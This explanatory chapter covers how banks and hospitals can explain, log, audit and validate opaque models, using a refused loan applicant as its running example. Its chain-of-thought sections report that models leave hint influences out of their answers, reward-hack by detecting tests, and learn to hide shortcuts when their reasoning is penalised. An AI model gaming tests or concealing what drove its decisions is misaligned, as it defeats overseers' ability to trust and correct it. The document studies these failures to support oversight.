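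The two lowest rates are the most worrying for a bank. A loan file may well contain information resembling the first two hints, such as a record that the bank turned the same person down last year or a colleague's opinion of her.

An applicant would normally see the model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young found, by a rough keyword count, that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer will leave out most of a long chain of thought anyway. Either way, a bank that wants to know what influenced a recommendation should read the reasoning as well as the final answer. This may not be possible, since several leading commercial models show customers only a shortened version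 of the reasoning.

In these tests the hint was part of the question. A bank's model would instead find most of its facts in documents, such as statements showing which charity the applicant supports. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's political or ethical leanings. The information was either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning. When an answer matched the user's leaning, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

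All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from the tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers in the transcripts. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the information came from a tool, its score was not detectably better with the written reasoning than without it, though a weaker monitor's score improved by about 0.02. The experiment did not involve loans, but a loan file combines both conditions that made the reasoning less informative.

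### Asking for full disclosure

If a bank instructs the model to disclose everything that influenced it, the model may also report influences that were not there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested such an instruction on 11 models in December 2025. Without it, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials, a figure that is not comparable with the rates above because it includes trials where the hint had no effect. With the instruction, they mentioned the hint every time, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of trials where the question contained none. In a further experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the hints more often.

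Mehta also asked the models after each answer whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them. In 99.4% of the trials without the instruction, they replied that they had noticed it. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had registered the hints but did not mention them. But the question is leading, and the hint was still in the conversation, so the models could have found it when they reread the text. A bank that asks its model whether the manager's remark affected the decision has the same problem, because a yes may show only that the remark is in the file.

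### When training rewards good-looking reasons

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut. For example, a model may write a program that passes its tests by detecting them and returning the expected values. Developers can often spot the shortcut because the model describes it openly in its written reasoning, so they may be tempted to penalise such passages.

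Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

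One small run is limited evidence, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty was set without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. At the end of the affected run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it had lost only part of its value as evidence.

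A model can avoid a penalty on its text either by no longer doing the forbidden thing or by no longer mentioning it, and training rewards both equally. Suppose a supervisor reads the reasoning behind 100 loan refusals to see whether the applicant's district, a forbidden ground, played a part. The district influenced ten refusals, and the reasoning mentions it in six of those. Of the 94 refusals whose reasoning doesn't mention the district, four were influenced by it, or about 4%. The vendor then penalises mentions of the district until the reasoning mentions it in only one of the ten. The bank treats its applicants exactly as before, but now 99 refusals don't mention the district, and nine of those were influenced by it, or about 9%. That is close to the 10% rate among all refusals, so the lack of a mention has become almost worthless as evidence that the district played no part.

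The bank could cause the same damage with good intentions. If it has loan officers rate the model's reasons and trains the model on the ratings, the model will learn to write reasons that loan officers like. Some of these reasons will be more accurate, but an officer who can't see what caused the refusal can't reward accuracy itself.

### Steps that the answer depends on

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable. Besides the hint tests, they cite cases where an error or a missing step in the reasoning did not change the answer. In one, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a derivation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues think this happens partly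 because the models are designed to run many calculations at once, several of which may lead to the same answer, while a written account has to give one step at a time.

Authors often ignore these limits. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 presented the technique as a way to make their systems interpretable. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

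In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. Any short text leaves out some causes. To test whether reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer, they replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time. They also had the models write their reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in hidden tags, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

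They are right that an omitted hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But the applicant gets one account of her refusal, not 16. If that account leaves out the manager's remark, she can't dispute the remark, whether the account is false or only incomplete.

Written reasoning is more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer on tasks that the model cannot do without it. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in a row while computing one word fragment. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found written reasoning to be more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. Barez and colleagues accept that this may happen on hard problems and recommend judging faithfulness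 task by task. They also note that some models improve when they produce meaningless filler such as rows of dots, so a model may need to write some text without needing those particular words.

A loan decision may include some steps that a model has to write out and others that it doesn't. A model may well have to write down a running total to work out an average income from twelve irregular payslips, and anyone can check the sum. It probably doesn't need to write anything to judge from the file that the applicant is a poor risk. The bank can therefore put some trust in the written arithmetic while doubting the model's explanation of why the applicant is a poor risk.

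### Compared with a human loan officer

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* (1977) that people, too, often give plausible but wrong explanations of their choices because they don't know what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave its position as a reason. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested similarly gave explanations that left out influences on their answers. Barez and colleagues treat this resemblance as an analogy and do not claim that language models think like people.

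A human loan officer might likewise turn the applicant down because of her accent and sincerely write that the problem was her late payments. The bank can rerun a model on the same case with only the applicant's accent changed, as often as it likes and for very little money, but it cannot make the officer forget the case and decide it again. So even if it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard than people, the bank has little excuse for passing on a model's reasons without testing them.

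### What the bank may tell the applicant

If a separate scoring model produced the 9% estimate and a language model only wrote the letter, the reasons in the letter explain a decision the language model did not make. The letter can be accurate only if the bank supplied the reasons, such as a counterfactual it had already checked on the scoring model.

If the language model made the recommendation and the bank followed it, the bank can test the stated reasons by changing the facts they mention. The model can give different answers to the same file, so the bank needs to run each version several times. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs on the applicant's real file, but in only 4 of 20 when the file shows one late payment instead of two. The bank then has good evidence that the second late payment mattered. If the model still recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs on the changed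 file, the bank should not give that payment as the reason, even if the model's stated reasoning emphasizes it.

How much the bank can honestly claim depends on which tests it has done:

| What the bank tells her | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| "The system wrote these reasons before it recommended refusal." | The stored text |
| "With one late payment fewer, the system would probably have recommended approval." | Repeated runs with only that fact changed |
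| "These were the main reasons." | Repeated runs that also change the other facts in the file, alone and in combination |
| "Your nationality played no part." | Runs that change her nationality and facts related to it, and a comparison of decisions across groups |

If the bank runs no tests, it can claim only what is in the first row, and it should add that the text may leave out what determined the decision. The last row needs the most evidence because the hint tests show that an influence can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

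A bank can also arrange the work so that the stated reason is the real one. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model translates a question into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. A bank can do the same for a loan by using a network only to read payslips and leaving the assessment to a scorecard.

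## Records and audits of the system as a whole

A bank that cannot say why its model returned 9% can still give a *system-level explanation*, an account of how it built, tested, governed and used the system. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has worked out what such an account could contain. According to the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of one particular decision. The guidance applies this distinction to six subjects, so there are twelve things the bank could tell the woman it refused:

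| Subject | Process | Her own case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the bank chose this model and these explanation tools | The reasons for the 9% |
| Responsibility | Who built, approved and manages the model | Whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which past loans the bank used for training | Which facts about her went in, and from where |
| Fairness | How the bank tested for bias | How the system treated similar applicants |
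| Safety and performance | How the bank measured accuracy | How uncertain an estimate like hers is |
| Impact | What effects the bank expected on people and society | What the refusal means for her |

With a black box, the bank can't fill in the top right cell, which is what most people mean by an explanation. The ICO calls it vital that people understand the reasons behind a decision, so it does not offer the other eleven cells as a replacement. The bank can fill in most of those eleven only if it has kept records and somebody has examined the system.

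### A record that someone can replay

After a complaint, the bank needs to be able to run the decision again. For the loan, it should store six things:

| Stored item | In her case | Question it answers after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The three hundred values that entered the model, with their sources | Was a fact wrong, and who supplied it? |
| Model version | The exact file in use that day | Would an earlier or later version have decided differently? |
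| Settings | The 6% limit and the rule for filling in missing facts | Did somebody change the limit? |
| Output | 9% | Did the fault arise in the model or after it? |
| Human action | Who confirmed the refusal, and what she had on her screen | Could a person have stopped it? |
| Time | When each step happened | Who else went through the same faulty version? |

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, has a similar list of items for log entries. It adds the hardware involved and calls for organisations to identify who is liable for correcting an error.

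If the applicant complains that 9% cannot be correct, the bank can load the stored version and feed in the stored facts. It gets 9% again, so nobody altered the number on its way to the loan officer. It then compares the facts with their sources and finds that one of the two late payments belonged to another customer with the same name. Without that payment, the same version returns 5%, so she should have had the loan. The bank now knows what caused the mistake, but it still doesn't know why the model returned 9% for the original facts. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of data use, similarly describes traceability in the 2019 guidelines as keeping records that make it possible to identify why a decision was wrong.

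If the rerun had returned 7%, something would be missing from the record. For example, the bank might have stored only her customer number, so the rerun looked up her details again after her income had changed. The bank should therefore store the values the model used. ETSI concedes that a detailed record of every decision could overload a fast system, but a lender doesn't have this problem. Three hundred numbers take up about 2.4 kilobytes, so a million applications would fit on a cheap memory stick.

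### Logs and documentation under the AI Act

From December 2027, high-risk systems such as credit models must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the maker and the deployer monitor it. The rule lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The bank has to work out for itself which events are relevant. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), mentions two European standards on logging that were still in development.

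Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If someone discovers a year later that a stranger's debt was on her file, the logs may already be gone. A separate rule requires banks to keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. Both duties cover only logs under the deployer's control. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers, the bank should make sure its contract gives it the logs.

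The maker also has to write technical documentation. The list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which dates from before the July 2026 amendments, includes:

- the general logic of the system, what it optimises for, and the assumptions and trade-offs behind its design
- where the training data came from and how the maker selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people
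- test reports, with dates and signatures
- changes to the system over its lifetime.

The annex also asks for "the relevance of the different parameters". A scorecard's maker could state this in three lines, but nobody could state it for each parameter of the bank's model.

A bank that uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the authorities of the results. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they risk, how people will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Like the technical documentation, the assessment is process-based, and the bank can complete it before the applicant applies.

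### What nobody can learn from a log

Suppose the log shows that the model returned 9% at 14:02:07 and that the loan officer confirmed the refusal at 14:02:11. A reader can infer that four seconds was too short to read the file. If the gap had been ten minutes, the reader couldn't tell whether the officer had studied the case or done something else. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who does what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised.

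A single record contains no information about other applicants. If someone with the same details got a loan the day before, the bank will find out only by comparing records. If the bank doesn't record nationality, for instance to avoid using it, an auditor can't compare refusals by nationality without getting that information elsewhere.

The most basic difficulty is that the bank writes its own log. After a complaint, it could replace the model file with one that is easier to defend, or raise the recorded risk estimate to justify a refusal that an officer had made on a whim.

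### Proving that everyone got the same rule

If the bank published its model, applicants could game it, competitors could copy it, and nobody could be sure that the bank had used the published version. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for an organisation to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. This property, which they call *procedural regularity*, requires that the organisation fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and that anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision.

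Their first tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A program combines the model file with a long random key to produce a short string of characters, which the bank publishes on 1 March. Nobody can work back from the string to the model. The bank also cannot later change even one parameter, because it has no practical way to find another file and key that produce the same string. The random key matters most when the contents are easy to guess. A sealed loan decision can only be "approved" or "refused", so if no key were used, an outsider could compute the string for each and see which matched.

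The bank makes three commitments for each applicant: A to the model and the 6% limit, B to her data, and C to the decision. It then uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If A is the same for everyone, the bank used the same rule for everyone, and if A was made before she applied on 10 March, the bank did not write the rule with her in mind. A court can later order the bank to reveal what it committed to. If the bank refuses, the court can assume the worst about the contents.

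A language model can give different answers to the same application, so a bank could rerun it until it got the answer it wanted. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues would have the program derive all its random choices from one starting number, the *seed*. The seed combines a number the applicant writes on her form with one the bank committed to in advance, so neither side controls the result.

These proofs establish less than they may appear to. Kroll and colleagues stress that an organisation can consistently apply a bad rule. The envelope would include the glitch that penalises people who opened an account in March. It would also include the stranger's late payment, because the proof covers which data the bank used, not whether they were true. The bank could prove that changing the applicant's sex would not have changed her score, but that proof would not cover other facts that correlate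 with sex. The methods can also be inefficient for some uses. They do provide a log that the bank can't rewrite, and they assure an auditor that the model in front of her is the one the bank used.

### Three ways to audit

An auditor can evaluate a system even if nobody can explain its outputs, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). How much she can learn depends on what she can access.

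With *queries alone*, she sends applications to the model and reads the estimates. She can change an applicant's nationality and see whether the 9% estimate changes, and the bank doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. But she learns only about the cases she tries. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. Kroll and colleagues call this the least powerful available method, because an auditor who sees an output change may not be able to tell what caused it or whether it matters. The audited firm can also prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests.

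With *access to the internals*, she can also read the code, the parameters and the training data. She could list every question in a random forest about the date an account was opened, and she might find the March glitch itself in the training data. Kroll and colleagues warn that source code alone is of little use for machine learning, because it contains the training method and not the rule that training produced.

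An *audit of the organisation* examines people and procedures. The auditor interviews staff and reads test reports to find out who chose the 6% limit, whether anybody tested the last update, and how often loan officers overrule the model. She may discover that they never overrule it, which she couldn't learn by querying the model. But a bank can have perfect paperwork and a bad model, so this audit can't replace the other two.

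### An AI auditor and 32 stroke models

To measure how well an auditor performs, someone needs models whose faults are already known. Liu and Yang made such models from the records of a trial with 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy:

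- The model underestimates the risk for a subgroup that makes up 6% to 13% of patients.
- An established risk factor lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- The predicted risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

The flaws were large. An underestimate in a subgroup, for example, turned a risk of 50% into 27%.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could invent patients and read a model's predictions for them, but it could not see inside the model. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied them. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

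Each audit had to include a *surrogate*, a formula that imitates the model. The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect copy, compared with 0.959 for a formula that an analyst fitted in a standard way. They typically had 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, so a clinician can't take them in at a glance, though an examiner can test them. Their estimates for individuals were off by enough, on average, to turn the loan applicant's 9% into about 8% or 10%. For neural networks, the average error was twice as large, enough to turn the 9% into 7% or 11.5%.

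GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. On that basis, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list.

It also reported a great many other problems, 1,132 in all. A program could check 1,089 of them against the models, and 60% failed the check, where Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They then looked into why:

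| Result for the 1,089 checkable reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| In the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real effects. Nearly all of the "too small" reports described small steps in the predictions of decision-tree models, which always change in steps. A typical step would change a predicted risk from 50% to 54%. Liu and Yang drew up these categories after seeing the results, and a report could count as "too small" no matter how tiny the effect was.

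The reports on clean models are more troubling. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run on clean models, against 10 on flawed ones. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed was not in the model. A supervisor who reads only the first item will therefore usually be right about a seriously flawed model but often wrong about a clean one, and she won't know in advance which kind she has. A program should check each report against the model before anybody acts on it, which requires only more queries.

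A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it use the same measures as the check. Still, a script is the better choice for faults that an auditor can describe in advance. A language model might be more useful for faults that nobody has thought of, but the experiment didn't test this, since the prompt named the three kinds.

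Letting GPT-6 Astra load the parameters of the two clean neural networks, as well as query them, barely improved its surrogates, which scored 0.951 compared with 0.947 for queries alone. This result doesn't contradict Kroll and colleagues, who had in mind software that people write in separately testable parts. A neural network's parameters have no such readable structure, and the auditor had no access to code or training data.

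The audits were much less useful as a source of medical knowledge. GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on a list of established risk factors. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. A standard statistical scan produced a shorter list, and 28% of its relationships held. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a test on the training data, the two sources did about equally well, at 33% and 30%. A faithful description of a model includes whatever noise the model has learned. If an auditor reports that a bank's model treats frequent moves as a sign of risk, that is evidence about the model, not about people who move.

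### What an audit does for one applicant

The refused applicant may object that an audit describes the system's behaviour across many cases, when she asked about her own, which may be an exception. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 refusals and finds that 20 rested on a mistake. The applicant learns that there is roughly a 2% chance that hers did too, but she doesn't learn whether it did and has no specific mistake to dispute.

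*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a case of this kind at an unnamed financial firm. The firm's fraud-detection model was right 98.46% of the time, and every indicator the firm monitored looked good. Then auditors asked why one transaction had been denied, and the firm could not give a reason that met the required standard, even though it had both SHAP and LIME. This is one author's account and nobody can check it, but it is plausible.

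The objection is weaker when the bank combines audits with records. Suppose an audit reveals that the model overestimates the risk of people who opened an account in March. The bank can search its records for every such applicant it refused, rerun each case on a repaired model, and write to those who should have had a loan. These applicants get a remedy even if they never complained, and nobody has to explain the original outputs. A reason given to one applicant would have helped only her, and only if she had recognised it as a mistake.

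Audits can find mistakes that follow a pattern. If the model makes a mistake because of a combination of thirty facts unique to one applicant, an audit is unlikely to find it, and replaying her record will return the same 9%. The bank can show her how it treated similar people, as the ICO suggests. If it refused 46 of the 50 applicants most like her, she has some evidence that it didn't single her out. But the bank decides who counts as similar, and the comparison is least informative for someone with an unusual file. The objection still holds for her, and somebody has to look at her case individually.

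### Who audits, and by what standard

A bank's own audit team knows the system best, but outsiders tend not to regard its work as independent. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how organisations run internal audits and partly to how rarely they share the results. External auditors avoid some of these problems. But an auditor whom the bank chooses and pays has an interest in being hired again, and still relies on the bank for the model, the data and the logs.

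A supervisor could reduce this dependence by appointing the auditor and requiring the bank to publish the findings. Commitments would stop the bank from showing the auditor a model with fewer flaws than the one it uses. The supervisor could also test auditors as Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra, by planting a flaw in a copy of the bank's model and seeing who finds it.

Even independent auditors have few agreed standards. Financial audits have established procedures and measures, but Verma and colleagues find that AI audits lack standard tools and metrics, and that documentation requirements are vague and seldom enforced. The stroke study shows how much the choice of standard matters. 60% of the reported problems failed under the rule Liu and Yang had set in advance, but only 15% would have failed under a rule that also accepted smaller effects and effects on a minority of patients. Two honest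 auditors could therefore give the same loan model very different reports, and a bank that chooses its own auditor can pick the one with the more favorable threshold.

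## Evidence that a model works, in place of reasons

An auditor who queries the bank's model may find faults in it, but a model without obvious faults can still predict repayment poorly. If the bank wants to rely on the 9% estimate without a reason, it has to show that the model's estimates have been accurate for people like the applicant. *Validation* produces that evidence by testing, before and during use, whether a model works for its intended purpose.

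### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before researchers understood how it worked. For decades they have also used lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both drugs because the drugs helped.

Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial early because more people in that group were getting lung cancer and dying than in the control group.

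Some defenders of black-box models in medicine conclude that when little is known about causes, test results are a better basis for trust than explanations. A hospital that rejects the more accurate model because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses. The argument doesn't apply to bridges, since an engineer can calculate why an arch will hold. Lending is closer to medicine, because nobody has a theory that predicts which borrowers will default, and even a scorecard only records what was correlated with default in the past.

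The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, and a randomised trial measures what happens to the people who take it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. A bank that tests its model once on old files and then updates it every quarter has done much less to show that the model works.

### When a belief in an unexplained output is justified

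Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turned this kind of argument into a theory of knowledge, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They wrote it for computer simulations, in answer to Humphreys's point that people can't know every relevant step of such a process. It adapts a principle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman:

If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable process, then S's belief in p is justified.

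Here m is a computer simulation, p is a claim about its results, and "reliable" means that m tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used an espresso machine as an illustration. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, which isn't true of a lucky cup from an unreliable one. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require the believer to show that the process is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for this, and the last column applies each one to the bank.

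| Source | For a simulation | For the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | The software runs the trained model correctly, and the estimates match repayments |
| Robustness analysis | Differently built models give the same result | Other models give similar estimates |
| Track record | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | Earlier versions did well or badly |
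| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the simulation | Experienced lenders judge the estimates |

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no way to measure how much each adds. They also admit they cannot say where the chain of justification ends, since the methods that supply the evidence must themselves be reliable.

Durán and Formanek expect much of this to apply to other uses of computers, if the right methods are available. But two of the four sources provide somewhat weaker evidence for a credit model. An engineer can verify a physics simulation against the equations it is meant to solve. The bank has no such equations, so verification shows only that the software correctly runs whatever training produced, including the March glitch.

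The problem is worse for robustness analysis. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations and the travel between them. Agreement between such different models is informative, but ten credit models trained on the same data may agree because they all learned the same mistake.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable model's result without any insight into how the model reached it, though they also see ethical concerns that reliability does not settle. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but emphasize the difference between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting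 on it. Durán and Jongsma write in *Response to our reviewers* that several critics shared a similar worry, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

In the loan example, the bank might have excellent evidence that about 9% of people like the applicant default. That evidence justifies believing the estimate, but whether the bank may refuse her a loan based on it also depends on other things, such as whether the estimate is partly a proxy for her nationality.

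### Validation or an explanation for each patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, defend validation on practical grounds. People hope that explanations will earn the trust of medical staff, make decisions transparent and reduce bias, but Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods are unlikely to do this for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal validation (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external validation (on patients from elsewhere) as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and warn against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

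*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, answers that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and a model more accurate together than they would be without it. A hospital can test this by giving half its doctors the explanations along with the model's outputs, giving the other half only the outputs, and comparing how many diagnoses each group gets right. It should not rely on asking the doctors how much they trust the model. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are presented and interpreted.

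This means that explanations also need to be validated. They may still be useful, and the question of what a patient may want to know for her own sake remains open.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vendor tests a model on n cases and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

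p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. So 3,000 clean trials support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most 0.1% of cases. They don't support a claim of 0.01%, which would take 30,000.

A few failures don't ruin the evidence, but they raise the limit:

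| Failures in 3,000 trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

The formula assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and that each test adds new information. Three thousand scans of 300 patients, ten scans each, may provide little more evidence than 300 scans of different patients. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients were under 18, a record with no failures puts an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate for children, fifty times the limit for the whole group. An updated model is strictly a new model, so the count of tests should start again, though nobody restarts it for a minor update.

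The vendor can also test many versions of a model and report only the best result. If each of 20 versions has a true failure rate of 0.1%, any one of them has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 64%, assuming their failures are independent. A customer who hears only about that version will think it is better than it is. The remedy is to test the version the vendor has already chosen on data that nobody used to choose it.

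Testing alone is an impractical way to show that very rare failures are rare enough. Aircraft designers conventionally aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, supporting that figure would require 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without an accident.

A bank can't tell from one borrower whether a 3% estimated risk of default was right. It has to check the model's *calibration*, meaning whether about 3% of all borrowers given that estimate default. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the bank should expect 30 defaults, but any number from about 20 to 40 could easily be due to chance.

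The bank can't do this for people at 9%, since it refuses them all, but it could lend to a random sample of applicants above its limit. If it made 200 such loans to people at 9% and 18 of them defaulted, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, so the bank wouldn't know whether these people belong above the 6% limit. With 1,000 loans and 90 defaults, the range narrows to roughly 7% to 11%. These loans cost the bank money, but without them its evidence for refusing the applicant comes entirely from people it accepted.

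### New places, real use and later years

A model can have the same error rates in two settings, yet a patient it flags can be more likely to have the disease in one than in the other. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where one in five has the disease, and 10,000 in a general screening programme, where one in a hundred does.

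| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 15% |

A doctor who learned to trust the alarm in the clinic would be badly wrong to trust it as much in the screening programme. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the 90% and the 5% stay the same, and a different scanner or mix of patients can change both. External validation therefore needs data from the kind of place where the model will be used. Developers should also test the model on harder inputs, such as blurred scans, until it fails, so that users know when it stops being accurate.

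A trial in actual use, comparing patients treated with and without the model, measures whether patients benefit. Accuracy on stored scans does not. A network may spot 95% of tumours in an archive and save nobody, because the radiologists who use it dismiss its alarms or were already finding the same tumours. If the model replaces a human judgement, the trial should also test the people who would otherwise make that judgement, since their errors are often less well documented than the model's.

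All of these tests should include results by subgroup, because an average of 95% could mean 96% for nine-tenths of patients and 86% for the rest.

A model can lose accuracy when new cases stop resembling the old ones, which is called *drift*. For a bank, a rise in interest rates may be enough to cause it. The bank's best evidence of drift arrives late, because a loan made today may not default for two years. In the meantime, the bank can watch for changes in who applies and for early missed payments. Rules don't always define adequate monitoring. Gigiu (2025) points out in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the two clinical-safety standards for software in Britain's National Health Service do not define how a supplier should document drift.

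### The asthma patients

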